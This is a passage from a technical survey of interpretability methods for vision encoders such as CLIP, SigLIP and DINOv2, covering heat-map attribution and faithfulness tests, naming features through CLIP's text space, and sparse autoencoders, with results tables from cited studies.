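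*Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* (2026) uses this method on CLIP, on the grounds that ordinary Integrated Gradients doesn't apply to a model with two encoders. That is too strong, because with the text held fixed, the similarity is a function of the image alone. Integrated Gradients can then divide it among the pixels, though not among pairs.

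Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, got pair scores by hiding things. Their method, FIxLIP, hides random patches and words, records the similarity $\nu(M)$ for each set $M$ of visible pieces, and fits a simple model to the results:

$$\nu(M)\approx e_0+\sum_{i\in M}e_i+\sum_{\{i,j\}\subseteq M}e_{ij}$$

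Here $e_i$ is the effect of one patch or word on its own, and $e_{ij}$ is the extra effect of two together. Each patch or word stays visible with probability $p$. A high $p$ keeps the images recognisable, which matters because an encoder may behave strangely on a mostly blank picture. CLIP encodes images and texts separately, so a program can encode a batch of masked images and a batch of masked texts once, then compare every image with every text. Each explanation used about two million of these combinations.

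They tested the methods on images composed of four photographs, with a text that named from one to four of the objects. The score is the share of the explanation that links words to the right photographs and separates them from the wrong ones. For CLIP ViT-B/32, a random explanation scores 0.25:

| Method | 1 object named | 2 objects | 4 objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ECLIP, one value per patch | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.28 |
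| XCLIP, by Möller and colleagues | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| FIxLIP, $p=0.7$ | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.85 |

Grad-ECLIP falls to near chance largely because its heat map has only one value per patch, which can't represent four words separately. Making a separate map for each word avoids some of the problem. The comparison still shows that a single heat map for a long caption is nearly useless for checking whether the model has matched words to objects.

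FIxLIP also predicted how the similarity changes when pieces are removed better than XCLIP and Grad-ECLIP did, though it had an advantage because the team fitted it to results of that kind. It also works on SigLIP and SigLIP 2, since it needs only their outputs. In the four-photograph test with one object named, the ViT-B/32 version of SigLIP 2 scored 0.90, compared with 0.83 for CLIP. In one example, which the team describes as the model being right for the wrong reasons, CLIP's strongest link was between the word "doll" and a patch of printed text that read "dollar".

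Gradient methods are much faster, taking about a second per map. *Grad-ECLIP* (2025) tests its maps on computer-drawn scenes in which the correct object is known, using words for shape, material, colour, size and position. The similarity between the map and the correct mask ranged from 0.67 for the best kind of word to 0.28 for the worst. Adding "left" or "right" did not change the map. This is probably due to CLIP, which is known to be poor at directions, but the map alone can't show whether the model or the method failed.

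*DAVE* (2026) presents a way to separate useful gradients from noise in vision transformers, and tests it on DINO and several supervised models. Its maps explain a predicted class, so for DINO they depend on a classification head as well as the encoder.

### Testing whether a map is faithful

A map is faithful if the regions it highlights are the ones that affect $g$. Neither a map's appearance nor its match with an object's outline is evidence that it is faithful. For example, the method in *LaFAM* (Karjauv and Albayrak, 2024) averages all the activation maps of a convolutional network's last layer. On SimCLR, the brightest point of the LaFAM map lay on the object in 92.1% of ImageNet images, compared with 88.3% for RELAX. Karjauv and Albayrak conclude that LaFAM is the better method. But LaFAM doesn't explain any particular number, so its success shows that a map can locate objects well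 without telling us what any output depends on.

Deletion and insertion tests are more direct. Deletion removes the pixels that the map ranks highest, a few at a time, and records how fast $g$ falls. Insertion starts from a blurred or blank image and restores the pixels in the same order. A faithful map gives a small area under the deletion curve and a large area under the insertion curve. Some studies, including Gairola's, remove the lowest-ranked pixels first, in which case a faithful map makes $g$ fall slowly.

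These tests suit encoders without classes, provided that one measures the number that the map explains. Lin and colleagues tested SimSiam, a self-supervised encoder, on small photographs. They used RISE to make the maps, and recorded the probability that a linear classifier gave to the reference set's class. In some tests the image belonged to that class, and in others it didn't. Each cell gives insertion, then deletion:

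| Map | Image from the reference class | Image from another class |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.329, 0.329 | 0.070, 0.070 |
| Label-free | 0.630, 0.283 | 0.039, 0.080 |
| COCOA | 0.663, 0.256 | 0.107, 0.031 |

The label-free map did well on images of the reference class and worse than random on the others. That doesn't necessarily make it unfaithful, because it explains the dog's embedding, while the test measured resemblance to cats. COCOA also wasn't always ahead. With Integrated Gradients, the label-free map had the better insertion score on images of the reference class, 0.403 against COCOA's 0.386.

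COCOA also came first when the team measured the number that COCOA explains, a result they call unsurprising. This is the proper test of faithfulness. Measuring the classifier's probability also tests whether the chosen number has much to do with the class the inspector has in mind. For a self-supervised encoder, it makes sense to report both scores and to include a random map as a baseline, because a deletion score means little without one.

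The main weakness of these tests is that the altered images are unlike anything in the training data. A grey square may change the embedding because the square itself is a strange object, and the result can depend on whether the filling is grey, blur or noise. Repeating the test with two kinds of filling is an easy way to check this. Insertion and deletion can also disagree, so a study's conclusion can depend on which one it relies on. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) relies mainly on insertion for images that CLIP classifies correctly.

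*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) proposed a different check, which replaces the network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back, and recomputes the map each time. If the map hardly changes, it must come from edges in the image or from the architecture, because nothing the network learned is left. The check needs no labels, so it works for all three kinds of encoder. For a label-free map, the fixed embedding $f(x)$ should also be recomputed with the random weights. For COCOA, a simpler variant keeps the encoder and replaces the reference set with random images. If the map stays the same, it wasn't explaining the reference set. Either check rules out only the worst methods, since a map can pass and still be wrong.

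Images for which the correct location of the heat map is known give the strongest evidence, but researchers have to build them. The grid test works directly for an encoder with a classification head and, with one text per cell, for CLIP and SigLIP. For DINO without a head, researchers can use COCOA with a reference set of lemon photographs, for example, and check whether the map falls on the lemon in a grid of four objects. Even then, the correct location is only approximately known, because an encoder may respond to the borders between cells or to a yellow object in a neighboring cell.

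In a stricter version of the test, an inspector adds a small mark to half the training images of one class, trains a head until it depends on the mark, and confirms this by removing the mark and checking that the score falls. A faithful map of that head's score has to highlight the mark. If it highlights the object instead, it has failed to show what the score depends on, which is what most people want from a heat map, even if it did well on the grid.

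## Naming what an encoder represents in words

A heat map can show that a bird's wing raised a score, but not whether the encoder responded to the wing's colour, texture or shape. Words can make that distinction. CLIP makes naming easy because it embeds images and texts in the same space. A researcher can take a vector from the image side, compare it with the vectors of thousands of phrases, and list the nearest phrases. The vector can represent a whole image or just the contribution of a single attention head or patch.

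Earlier researchers named CLIP's units by looking at the images that activated them. In 2021, Goh and colleagues used this method to find "multimodal neurons", units that respond to the same subject in different forms, such as a photograph and a drawing.

### Splitting CLIP's output into contributions

Each layer of a vision transformer adds its result to the token vectors instead of replacing them, so the final class token is a sum. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, used this to split the embedding $M(I)$ of an image:

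$$M(I)=P\,z^0_{\text{cls}}+\sum_{\ell}P\,[\text{MSA}^{\ell}]_{\text{cls}}+\sum_{\ell}P\,[\text{MLP}^{\ell}]_{\text{cls}}$$

$P$ is the matrix that carries the class token into the shared space. The attention terms split further, by attention head $h$ and token $i$:

$$P\,[\text{MSA}^{\ell}]_{\text{cls}}=\sum_{h}\sum_{i}c_{i,\ell,h},\qquad c_{i,\ell,h}=a_i^{\ell,h}\,P\,W^{\ell,h}z_i^{\ell-1}$$

Here $a_i^{\ell,h}$ is the attention weight from the class token to token $i$, and $W^{\ell,h}$ combines the attention head's value and output matrices. The formulas leave out normalisation, which is handled separately. Every $c_{i,\ell,h}$ lies in the shared space, so it can be compared with text. Summing over $i$ gives the contribution of an attention head, and summing over $\ell$ and $h$ gives that of a patch.

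To find out which contributions matter, the team replaced them with their averages over ImageNet and measured how well CLIP still classified images from class names. Replacing every MLP's contribution in ViT-L/14 lowered accuracy from 75.25% to 74.12%. Replacing the attention layers before the last four also made little difference, but replacing the last four as well reduced accuracy drastically, which leaves the 64 attention heads in those four layers to describe.

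This experiment measures only direct effects. It changes what a layer adds to the output but leaves the inputs to later layers unchanged, so an early MLP could be essential to the network and still appear to contribute almost nothing.

### Finding texts that describe an attention head

The team's algorithm, TextSpan, starts with 3,498 sentences about images, which ChatGPT wrote. It collects one attention head's contributions $c_k$ over many images and computes their dot products with the vector $r_t$ of each text. It picks the text whose dot product varies most from image to image, removes that direction, and repeats:

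$$t^*=\arg\max_t\ \operatorname{Var}_k(c_k\cdot r_t),\qquad c_k\leftarrow c_k-\frac{c_k\cdot r_{t^*}}{\lVert r_{t^*}\rVert^2}\,r_{t^*}$$

After each pick, the method removes that text's direction from the remaining texts, so that the next pick adds something new. The resulting list describes what an attention head distinguishes. For one head, the top texts included descriptions of a semicircular arch, an isosceles triangle and an oval, so the team labelled it "shapes". Others seem to specialise in colours, textures, counting or places, but many of the 64 heads have no such theme.

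In one test, the team kept only the part of each attention head's contribution that lay along its 60 chosen texts and replaced everything else with averages. Accuracy was 72.77%, close to the original. This is weaker evidence for the chosen texts than it looks, because an attention head in this model can vary in only about 64 dimensions, and almost any 60 independent directions would capture most of that variation. Stronger evidence is that the texts gave higher accuracy than random directions for every number of texts tested.

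A better test of the names is to use them to choose which attention heads to remove. The Waterbirds dataset contains images of water birds and land birds pasted onto backgrounds of water or land, and CLIP often misclassifies birds on mismatched backgrounds, such as land birds on water. Gandelsman's team removed the contributions of the heads they had labelled as responding to places. As a control, they removed ten random heads in each of five trials and kept the best result. The table gives the percentage accuracy for the worst-performing combination of bird and background.

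| Attention heads removed | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.6 | 47.7 | 37.2 |
| Ten at random, best of five tries | 52.3 | 57.7 | 37.0 |
| Those labelled as responding to places | 57.5 | 72.9 | 43.3 |

The names helped identify which attention heads to remove, most clearly in ViT-L/14. Choosing heads by their place names gained 25 points there, but the best random removal gained 10, so the names account for about 15 points of the gain.

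The patches' contributions form a heat map for any text. On ImageNet images with outlined objects, these maps had an average overlap of 54.5% with the correct regions, compared with 47.5% for Chefer and colleagues' attribution method. As with other maps from late layers, a patch's contribution can also reflect what other parts of the image show.

### Labelling single units with CLIP

DINOv2 and supervised encoders have no text encoder, but CLIP can look at the same images. Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, name a unit of any network in three steps. They run CLIP on a set of images and a vocabulary to get the similarity of every image to every word. They record how strongly the unit responds to each image. Then they choose the word that best fits the images with the strongest responses:

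$$\text{score}(t)=\sum_i\log\big(1+w_i\,(p(t\mid x_i)-1)\big)-\lambda\log p(t)$$

Here $p(t\mid x_i)$ is the probability CLIP assigns to word $t$ for image $x_i$. The weight $w_i$ falls from 0.998 for the unit's top image to 0.97 for the hundredth and is zero after that. The last term penalises words that fit most units in the layer.

The output units of a classifier have known names, so they can be used to test a naming method. On a supervised ResNet-50, with the 1,000 class names as the vocabulary and ImageNet photographs as the images, CLIP-Dissect named 95% of the output units correctly. With plain cosine similarity as the score, it named 16% correctly. Hidden units are harder, and in an evaluation of 500 random ones, the descriptions were a good match for 65.5% on average.

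The method needs only activations, so it also works on DINOv2 units. But the 95% figure doesn't apply to them, because DINOv2's training doesn't tie any units to class names.

### A linear map into CLIP's space

Naming units one at a time misses directions that run across many units. Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023), in *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment*, translate the whole embedding instead. They run an encoder $f$ and CLIP's image encoder on the same images and fit the linear map that best predicts CLIP's vector from the other one:

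$$\min_{W,b}\ \frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\lVert Wf(x_n)+b-f_{\text{CLIP}}(x_n)\rVert^2$$

Fitting the map needs no labels, and a fifth of ImageNet's training images was roughly enough. One can then compare its output, $Wf(x)+b$, with any text. For many pairs of models, the map explained more than 60% of the variance in the target vectors.

With this map, self-supervised ViTs trained without labels or text sorted ImageNet animals into 17 broad groups with 85% accuracy. Most encoders did barely better than chance on digits. Most beat CLIP at naming colours, but the test used 11 plain swatches, one per colour. For a supervised ResNet-50 on real photographs, colours were the least reliable of 28 attributes and object parts the most reliable.

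The team also mapped the class vectors of three ImageNet classifiers into CLIP's space and had a language model write one word for each. People judged the word relevant to the class for 95.1% of ResNet-50's vectors and 92.2% of those from a classification head on DINO. However, class vectors are an easy case because their training ties them to nameable categories.

### Describing attention heads in other encoders

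Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2024), in *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP*, combined the two ideas. They split an encoder's output into contributions $c_i$ and give each contribution its own linear map $f_i$ into CLIP's space. They train the maps so that the sum matches CLIP's vector $z$ for the same image:

$$\mathcal L=\mathbb E\Big[1-\cos\Big(\sum_i f_i(c_i),\,z\Big)\Big]+\lambda\sum_i\lVert f_i^{\top}f_i-I\rVert_F$$

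The second term keeps each map close to a rotation. Without it, a map could enlarge a minor part of a contribution until it looked like the main one.

The names can be checked on DeiT, a supervised encoder, because its classification head can also be used to name its parts. Each part gets ten class names from DeiT's head and ten from the maps into CLIP. On average, 18.5% of the names agree, compared with 8% when all parts share one map and about 1% for random lists. The names from CLIP are therefore informative, but most of the ten differ from those given by DeiT's head.

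DINO and DINOv2 have no such head to check against. The team ranked the parts by their importance for properties such as colour or location and compared the ranking with one based on CLIP's similarity scores. The rank correlation averaged 0.72 for DINO, 0.70 for DINOv2 and 0.68 for DeiT. For DINOv2, it was 0.86 for location but only 0.51 for shape. Both rankings came from CLIP, so the correlations show that they are consistent but don't test the names independently.

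Removing parts is again more informative. One experiment removed the ten most location-specific parts of each encoder, then tested the encoder on a new version of Waterbirds.

| Encoder | Worst group, before and after (%) | Water birds on water, before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 50.7, 74.4 | 92.0, 81.4 |
| DeiT | 73.3, 81.5 | 98.5, 97.1 |
| DINO | 80.0, 91.1 | 98.5, 94.4 |
| DINOv2 | 96.7, 97.8 | 99.4, 98.9 |

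Accuracy fell where the background had been helping and rose where it had been misleading, as expected if these parts represent the background. DINOv2's accuracy had almost no room to improve, so its result is weak evidence about whether the method works. The comparison also lacks a control with random parts, and in Gandelsman's experiment such a control produced much of the gain.

Balasubramanian and colleagues found that several parts of an encoder usually respond to the same property, and that one part often responds to several properties. Giving each attention head a single label is therefore too simple, even when the label is correct.

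### Naming a DINOv2 feature and checking the name

Suppose an inspector has found a feature in DINOv2's class-token output, with direction $d$ and strength $a(x)=d\cdot f(x)$. Moving the embedding one unit along $d$ moves the mapped vector by $Wd$, and the constant $b$ drops out. The score of a text with vector $y_t$ is then

$$s_t=\cos\big(Wd,\;y_t-\bar y\big)$$

where $\bar y$ is the average vector of all the texts in the vocabulary. Suppose "zebra" comes first and "stripes" second.

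Ranking texts always puts one first, even if CLIP's space doesn't encode the feature. So the inspector first fits a probe that predicts $a(x)$ from CLIP's image vectors and tests it on new images. If the probe fails, the list of names is not evidence of what the feature represents.

If it succeeds, the next step is to see whether the name predicts the feature's strength. The inspector collects 100 new photographs each of zebras, striped fabric, plain horses and empty grassland. People sort them, because using CLIP would repeat any mistake that CLIP made in the naming. The usual score is the AUROC, the share of pairs in which the image that fits the name has the stronger activation:

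$$\text{AUROC}=\frac{1}{n_+n_-}\sum_{x\in X_+}\sum_{x'\in X_-}\mathbf 1\big[a(x)>a(x')\big]$$

A name that is no better than chance scores 0.5. Suppose that every striped image activates the feature more than every image without stripes, and that a zebra image activates it more than an image of striped fabric in 55% of pairs. Then "zebra" scores $(0.55+1+1)/3=0.85$ and "stripes" scores 1. The feature therefore responds to stripes, and the map's first choice, "zebra", was wrong.

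Without the striped fabric, both names would have scored 1. The check's reliability depends on its contrasting images, which should include things that match one part of the name's meaning but not another. Scoring the feature against names chosen for other features gives a baseline.

In the closest published check, Moayeri and colleagues predicted the 28 attributes from the similarity between text and the mapped vectors of a supervised ResNet-50, with an average AUROC of 0.8. In the zebra example, a wrong name scored higher than 0.8.

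### Learning a concept from example images

One can also skip CLIP and define a concept by examples. Kim and colleagues popularised this in 2018 under the name concept activation vectors. An inspector collects images with the concept and images without it, runs the encoder on both, and fits a linear classifier to the vectors. The classifier's weight vector, scaled to length 1, is the concept vector $v$. If a head $g$ sits on the encoder, its sensitivity to the concept is the slope of its output along $v$:

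$$S(x)=\nabla g\big(f(x)\big)\cdot v$$

Naming a vector from example images works the same way for all three kinds of encoder. The name comes from the person who chose the images, so a bad name isn't a fault in the encoder. If all the "striped" examples show zebras, the vector may represent zebras, hooves or savannah. The method also finds only concepts that someone thought to collect images for. Each new concept requires a new set of images, whereas a text map requires only a phrase.

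### Reading visual tokens through a language model

The words can also come from a multimodal language model. In these models, a small network called a projector turns the encoder's patch tokens into vectors that the language model can process. The encoder and language model often stay frozen while the projector is trained. In *LATENTLENS*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) name these visual tokens by comparing them with the language model's vectors for words in context. They ran about three million captions through the language model and stored each word's vector at eight layers. They then describe each visual token with the words whose stored vectors are nearest to it, such as "clocks" from a caption about a stone tower with gold clocks.

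GPT-5 judged a visual token interpretable if any of its top five words fitted the patch or the image. Across 15 multimodal models and all layers, it judged 68% of visual tokens interpretable. The figure was 32% when tokens were compared with the model's input vocabulary, and 24% when they were compared with its output vocabulary. GPT-5 agreed substantially with people on 1,020 cases (a Cohen's kappa of 0.68, where 1 is perfect agreement).

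The team built nine of the models by pairing each of three language models with each of CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2 and training only the projector. In almost all of these models, including those with DINOv2, 60% to 85% of tokens were interpretable. But GPT-4o scored the captions from the CLIP and SigLIP models at an average of 6.8 out of 10, and those from the DINOv2 models at 4.4. On a picture of printed text, CLIP's tokens matched the exact words, while DINOv2's matched generic words like "screenshot".

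*Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (Kravets, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger difference between encoders, in favour of DINOv2. The researchers trained the projector so that visual tokens fit a dictionary of features that already had labels from text, then took the most active features whose labels named an object. The token that activated the feature most lay inside that object's bounding box in 92.7% of cases for DINOv2 and 20.1% for CLIP. I-JEPA, a self-supervised encoder that predicts the vectors of hidden regions, scored 70.2%. CLIP did better with larger language models but stayed well behind.

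These results are compatible because Krojer's judge accepted a word for something elsewhere in the image, and Kravets's test didn't. A CLIP token can have a sensible name that describes another part of the image. DINOv2's names are more useful for identifying what is at a given place, even though CLIP is the model with a text encoder.

In both studies, training shaped the projector to suit a language model, so the words describe the encoder and projector together. Krojer and colleagues didn't test whether the words they found affect the model's answers, but Kravets and colleagues changed the labelled features at chosen patches and so removed or replaced objects in the model's answers.

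### Where borrowed names go wrong

CLIP's image vectors and text vectors occupy separate regions of the shared space, a separation known as the modality gap. Write an image vector as $\mu_I+u$ and a text vector as $\mu_T+v$, where $\mu_I$ and $\mu_T$ are the averages. Their similarity is

$$(\mu_I+u)\cdot(\mu_T+v)=\mu_I\cdot\mu_T+\mu_I\cdot v+u\cdot\mu_T+u\cdot v$$

Only the last term measures how well this text fits this image. The term $\mu_I\cdot v$ gives some texts a high score for every image. Subtracting each text's average score over many images removes this term, and a name that disappears after this correction had little to do with the feature.

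Krojer and colleagues found a related problem in three off-the-shelf multimodal models, where a few text vectors were the nearest neighbours of most visual tokens, whatever the image showed. In November 2026, they reported that standardising each coordinate separately for images and text removed these neighbours. The share of interpretable tokens then stayed at roughly 50% to 80% across all layers, whereas before it had dropped steeply.

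The vocabulary also limits how accurate the labels can be. Oikarinen and Weng measured the similarity between CLIP-Dissect's labels and the true class names, where 1 means identical. The score was 0.42 with a vocabulary of 3,000 common English words, 0.53 with 20,000, and 0.97 with the class names. The choice of images matters too. Accuracy on the output units fell from 95% to 46% when CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, replaced ImageNet.

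*Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) replaces the fixed vocabulary with candidate descriptions that language models write for each image and its predicted class. These should give more precise names, but because they are plausible descriptions of the class, they are likely to miss shortcuts such as a hospital's logo in the corner of an X-ray classified as pneumonia. A general vocabulary with some deliberately odd entries is safer for finding shortcuts.

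Names also inherit CLIP's biases. If CLIP places photographs of women in white coats nearer to "nurse" than to "doctor", a DINOv2 feature for white coats may get the name "nurse", though DINOv2 learned nothing about either job. CLIP-Dissect sometimes gives a unit a higher-level name than its behaviour warrants, and Oikarinen and Weng warn that it may fail on specialised images such as astronomical ones.

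The two kinds of encoder also respond to different things. *Data or Language Supervision* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained CLIP and DINO with the same architecture on the same data, and found that CLIP captured more about object categories and text, while DINO responded more to colours and styles. Translating DINO's features into CLIP's space therefore risks losing the information most characteristic of DINO, and a feature that translates poorly can look meaningless.

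Some properties have no common word. *Beyond Object-Level Alignment* (2026) notes that captions rarely describe luminance or spatial frequency (how fine a pattern is). An encoder can represent both precisely, but the nearest phrase will still be something like "a blurry photo". Concept vectors work better for such properties because an inspector can generate images that differ only in the fineness of a pattern, without naming it.

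### Evidence that encoders share a geometry

A name borrowed from CLIP can also describe the encoder it is applied to, because separately trained encoders arrange concepts in similar ways. If DINOv2 places images of cats near those of dogs and far from those of lorries, and a text encoder does the same with their captions, a linear map between the two mostly translates structure they already share.

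Maniparambil, Akshulakov and colleagues (2024), in *Do Vision and Language Encoders Represent the World Similarly?*, measured this with centred kernel alignment (CKA). For $N$ images and their captions, let $K$ be the table of similarities between every pair of images and $L$ the same table for the captions, both centred so that rows and columns average zero:

$$\text{CKA}=\frac{\operatorname{tr}(KL)}{\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}(KK)\,\operatorname{tr}(LL)}}$$

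For DINOv2 and a text encoder trained without images, CKA was 0.72 on 5,000 captioned photographs. Shuffling all the captions reduced it to 0.01.

They then used the similarity to match images with captions. Given 320 correct pairs, an algorithm had to match 500 more images to their shuffled captions by making the two tables agree as well as possible. Random guessing would match about one image correctly. They also fitted a linear map to 320 pairs and used it for the same matching task and to classify images from 100 ImageNet classes. All figures are in percent.

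| Image encoder | Captions matched by geometry | Captions matched by linear map | Images classified by linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-L | 72.3 | 42.7 | 76.1 |
| DINOv2-L | 66.0 | 45.1 | 73.5 |
| Supervised ConvNeXt | 66.1 | 31.3 | 84.5 |

CLIP's image encoder was paired here with a text encoder it wasn't trained with. With its own text encoder, it matched 97.1% of the captions. DINOv2 comes close to CLIP under equal conditions without any text in training, which is good evidence that its categories come largely from the encoder itself rather than from the linear map. The supervised encoder is best at classes and worst at matching captions through the map, as expected from training on labels.

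The similarity depends on the training data. Maniparambil and colleagues found that larger and better-curated training sets brought encoders closer to text, and that self-supervised encoders trained only on ImageNet were further from text than supervised ones. A borrowed name is therefore better justified in DINOv2 than in the original DINO.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) gives a less favourable result. It compares 14 DINOv2 and DINOv3 models with 23 language models on 161 class names, using a score based on how many of the ten nearest neighbours the models share. The class tokens scored 0.215, where 1 would be full agreement. A second measure, which compares the models through an added ImageNet classifier, gave 0.140. That is well above the 0.014 for shuffled names but below the 0.174 for a control with randomised encoder blocks and a refitted classifier,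 so some of the apparent agreement can come from the classifier's training on labels.

Two encoders with high CKA can also have large local differences, because broad distinctions such as animals versus vehicles account for much of the score. High CKA is therefore much stronger evidence for borrowing a name like "dog" for a DINOv2 feature than for borrowing one like "wet fur", and it is almost no evidence for borrowing a name for film grain.

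## Finding features with sparse autoencoders

A layer's individual units are poor candidates for features if each one mixes several properties. Researchers use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to look for better candidates. An SAE learns a large dictionary of directions without labels and represents each of the layer's vectors as a sum of a few of them. SAEs became popular in research on language models, and since 2024 researchers have trained them on all three kinds of image encoder.

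### Why one unit may respond to unrelated things

In Inception v1, an older supervised network, a single unit responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars (*Towards Monosemanticity*, Anthropic, 2023). The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network can represent more properties than it has units by giving each property its own direction and letting the directions overlap.

Suppose a layer has two units and must represent fur, water and metal. It could use the directions $(1,0)$ for fur, $(-0.5,0.87)$ for water and $(-0.5,-0.87)$ for metal. The first unit then rises with fur and falls with water or metal, and the second rises with water and falls with metal, so neither has a single meaning. A patch of water with strength 2 gives the vector $(-1,1.73)$, whose dot products with the three directions are −1, 2 and −1. Keeping only the largest still recovers the water exactly. A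 patch of wet metal gives $(-1,0)$, and keeping only one direction would miss either the water or the metal. Superposition works only if few properties are present at once, and an SAE relies on the same assumption.

### How a TopK sparse autoencoder works

For a token vector $v$ with $d$ numbers, a TopK SAE with $m$ features computes

$$z=\text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(v-b)\big),\qquad \hat v=b+\sum_{j=1}^{m}z_j\,d_j$$

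The matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ gives every feature a score, and TopK keeps the $k$ largest scores and sets the rest to zero. The reconstruction $\hat v$ is the sum of the remaining features' directions $d_j$, each multiplied by the feature's strength $z_j$. Training adjusts $W_{\text{enc}}$, the directions and the bias $b$ to minimise $\lVert v-\hat v\rVert^2$ over millions of tokens, while the image encoder stays frozen.

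The first SAEs kept all positive scores and added a penalty $\lambda\sum_j|z_j|$ to the loss, so $\lambda$ controlled sparsity only indirectly. BatchTopK, a newer variant, keeps the $n\times k$ largest scores across a batch of $n$ tokens, which lets a complicated patch use more features than a plain one. *Beyond Semantics* (Ro, Choi and Kim, 2026) used BatchTopK with typical settings. Its dictionary for CLIP ViT-B/16, whose tokens have 768 numbers, had 24,576 features, of which about 30 were active per token.

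A small $k$ forces the SAE to describe each token with few features, which increases the reconstruction error. A larger $k$ reduces the error, but a feature may then represent a fragment that means little alone. One feature in a small dictionary may cover several related properties, such as "striped belly", which a larger dictionary may split into a feature for stripes and another for bellies. A general feature can also fail to activate on some of the things it seems to represent. For example, a "bird" feature may not activate on owls because the dictionary has a separate feature for them, so its absence doesn't show that the image contains no bird.

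### Measuring the quality of a dictionary

The standard measure of reconstruction is the fraction of variance unexplained:

$$\text{FVU}=\frac{\sum_n\lVert v_n-\hat v_n\rVert^2}{\sum_n\lVert v_n-\bar v\rVert^2}$$

where $\bar v$ is the average token. Ro's team reported it for SAEs with the same settings on several encoders, along with the cosine similarity between the original and reconstructed vectors.

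| Encoder | FVU, all tokens | FVU, high-norm tokens | Cosine similarity, all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT3-B (supervised) | 0.215 | 0.101 | 0.900 |
| DINOv2-B | 0.039 | 0.001 | 0.911 |
| DINOv2-L | 0.115 | 0.001 | 0.917 |
| CLIP-B/16 | 0.099 | 0.021 | 0.923 |
| CLIP-L/14 | 0.176 | 0.042 | 0.873 |
| SigLIP 2-B | 0.030 | 0.001 | 0.948 |

The SAE fits DINOv2-B much better than CLIP-B/16 as measured by FVU, but slightly worse as measured by cosine similarity. High-norm tokens probably explain the disagreement, because a token with ten times the norm of the others counts about a hundred times as much in the FVU. The SAE reconstructs DINOv2's high-norm tokens almost perfectly, which can hide larger errors on ordinary patches. Reporting the FVU for ordinary tokens alone would avoid this. The table also shows that two sizes of DINOv2 can differ more than two kinds of encoder.

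Someone who studies only an SAE's features will miss whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct. An FVU of 0.1 may be harmless, or the unexplained tenth of the variance may encode the faint texture that a medical head depends on. One can check by feeding $\hat v$ to the head in place of $v$ and measuring how much accuracy falls.

A feature is dead if it never activates on a large set of images. Dead features waste part of the dictionary, and papers should always report what fraction of features are dead. Ro and colleagues used a common remedy, an extra loss which trains features that have not activated recently to reconstruct the current error $v-\hat v$.

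### Dictionaries that differ between runs

Two SAEs trained on the same vectors can reconstruct them equally well with different features. A simple test is to train a second SAE from another random seed, scale all directions to length 1, and find the closest match for each feature:

$$\text{stability}=\frac1m\sum_{k}\max_{j}\ d_k\cdot d'_j$$

*Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) showed that identical SAEs trained on similar data can produce sharply different dictionaries. This is a serious problem for an audit, because a feature found in only one run may be an accident of that run. *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Dokme and Vishwanath, 2026) reported quality scores that varied by less than 1% across three seeds, but average scores can agree even if the features differ.

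Fel's team proposed a remedy that ties each direction to the data:

$$d_k=\sum_i w_{ki}\,c_i+\epsilon_k,\qquad w_{ki}\ge 0,\quad \sum_i w_{ki}=1$$

The $c_i$ are representative token vectors, the weights $w_{ki}$ mix them, and $\epsilon_k$ allows a small departure, so each direction stays close to the image data. This constraint made the dictionaries much more stable while keeping reconstruction close to that of ordinary SAEs. Stability is best treated as a minimum requirement for meaningful features, since any sufficiently tight constraint would make different training runs produce similar dictionaries.

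Directions from different layers or encoders lie in different spaces, so their dot products are meaningless, but their activations can be compared. Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (*Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, 2026) ranked images by how strongly they activated each feature, then looked for the feature elsewhere with the most similar ranking. They found that features shift between layers mostly early in training, and more often towards earlier layers. The best match among thousands of candidates will look fairly good by chance, so this method needs a baseline with shuffled images.

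### Choices that can reverse a comparison

**Layer and token.** Ro's team trained on the last layer of CLIP and SigLIP 2, the 11th of DINOv2-B's 12 layers, and the 9th of DeiT3-B's. They had reasons for choosing these layers, but a difference between the resulting dictionaries could come from depth. Results also differ between class tokens and patch tokens. A common measure, the monosemanticity score of Pach and colleagues, is the average similarity of the images that activate a feature, with more weight on the images that activate it most strongly. Scores were roughly 0.1 to 0.6 in their work on image-level vectors, but at most 0.106 for the patch-token SAEs in Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*.

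**Training images.** An SAE can't learn a feature for something that rarely appears in its training images. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on photographs of birds. The features matched to "purple underparts" responded most to birds without purple underparts, probably because few birds in the set have them. A missing feature may therefore reflect the image set.

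*Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (Olson, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) trained ImageNet classifiers on SAE features. Classifiers using DINOv2 features kept their accuracy over a wide range of sparsity penalties, but those using CLIP features lost accuracy when the penalty was high. Comparing the two models only at a high penalty would therefore favour DINOv2.

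**The type of SAE.** Chiaburu's team scored features by asking a language model to guess, from captions of image patches, what a feature responds to, and then to predict its strength on other patches. The score is the correlation between predicted and true strengths. These are the averages on a 100-class subset of ImageNet:

| Type of SAE | DINOv2 | Supervised ViT | SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a sparsity penalty | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.35 |
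| TopK | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
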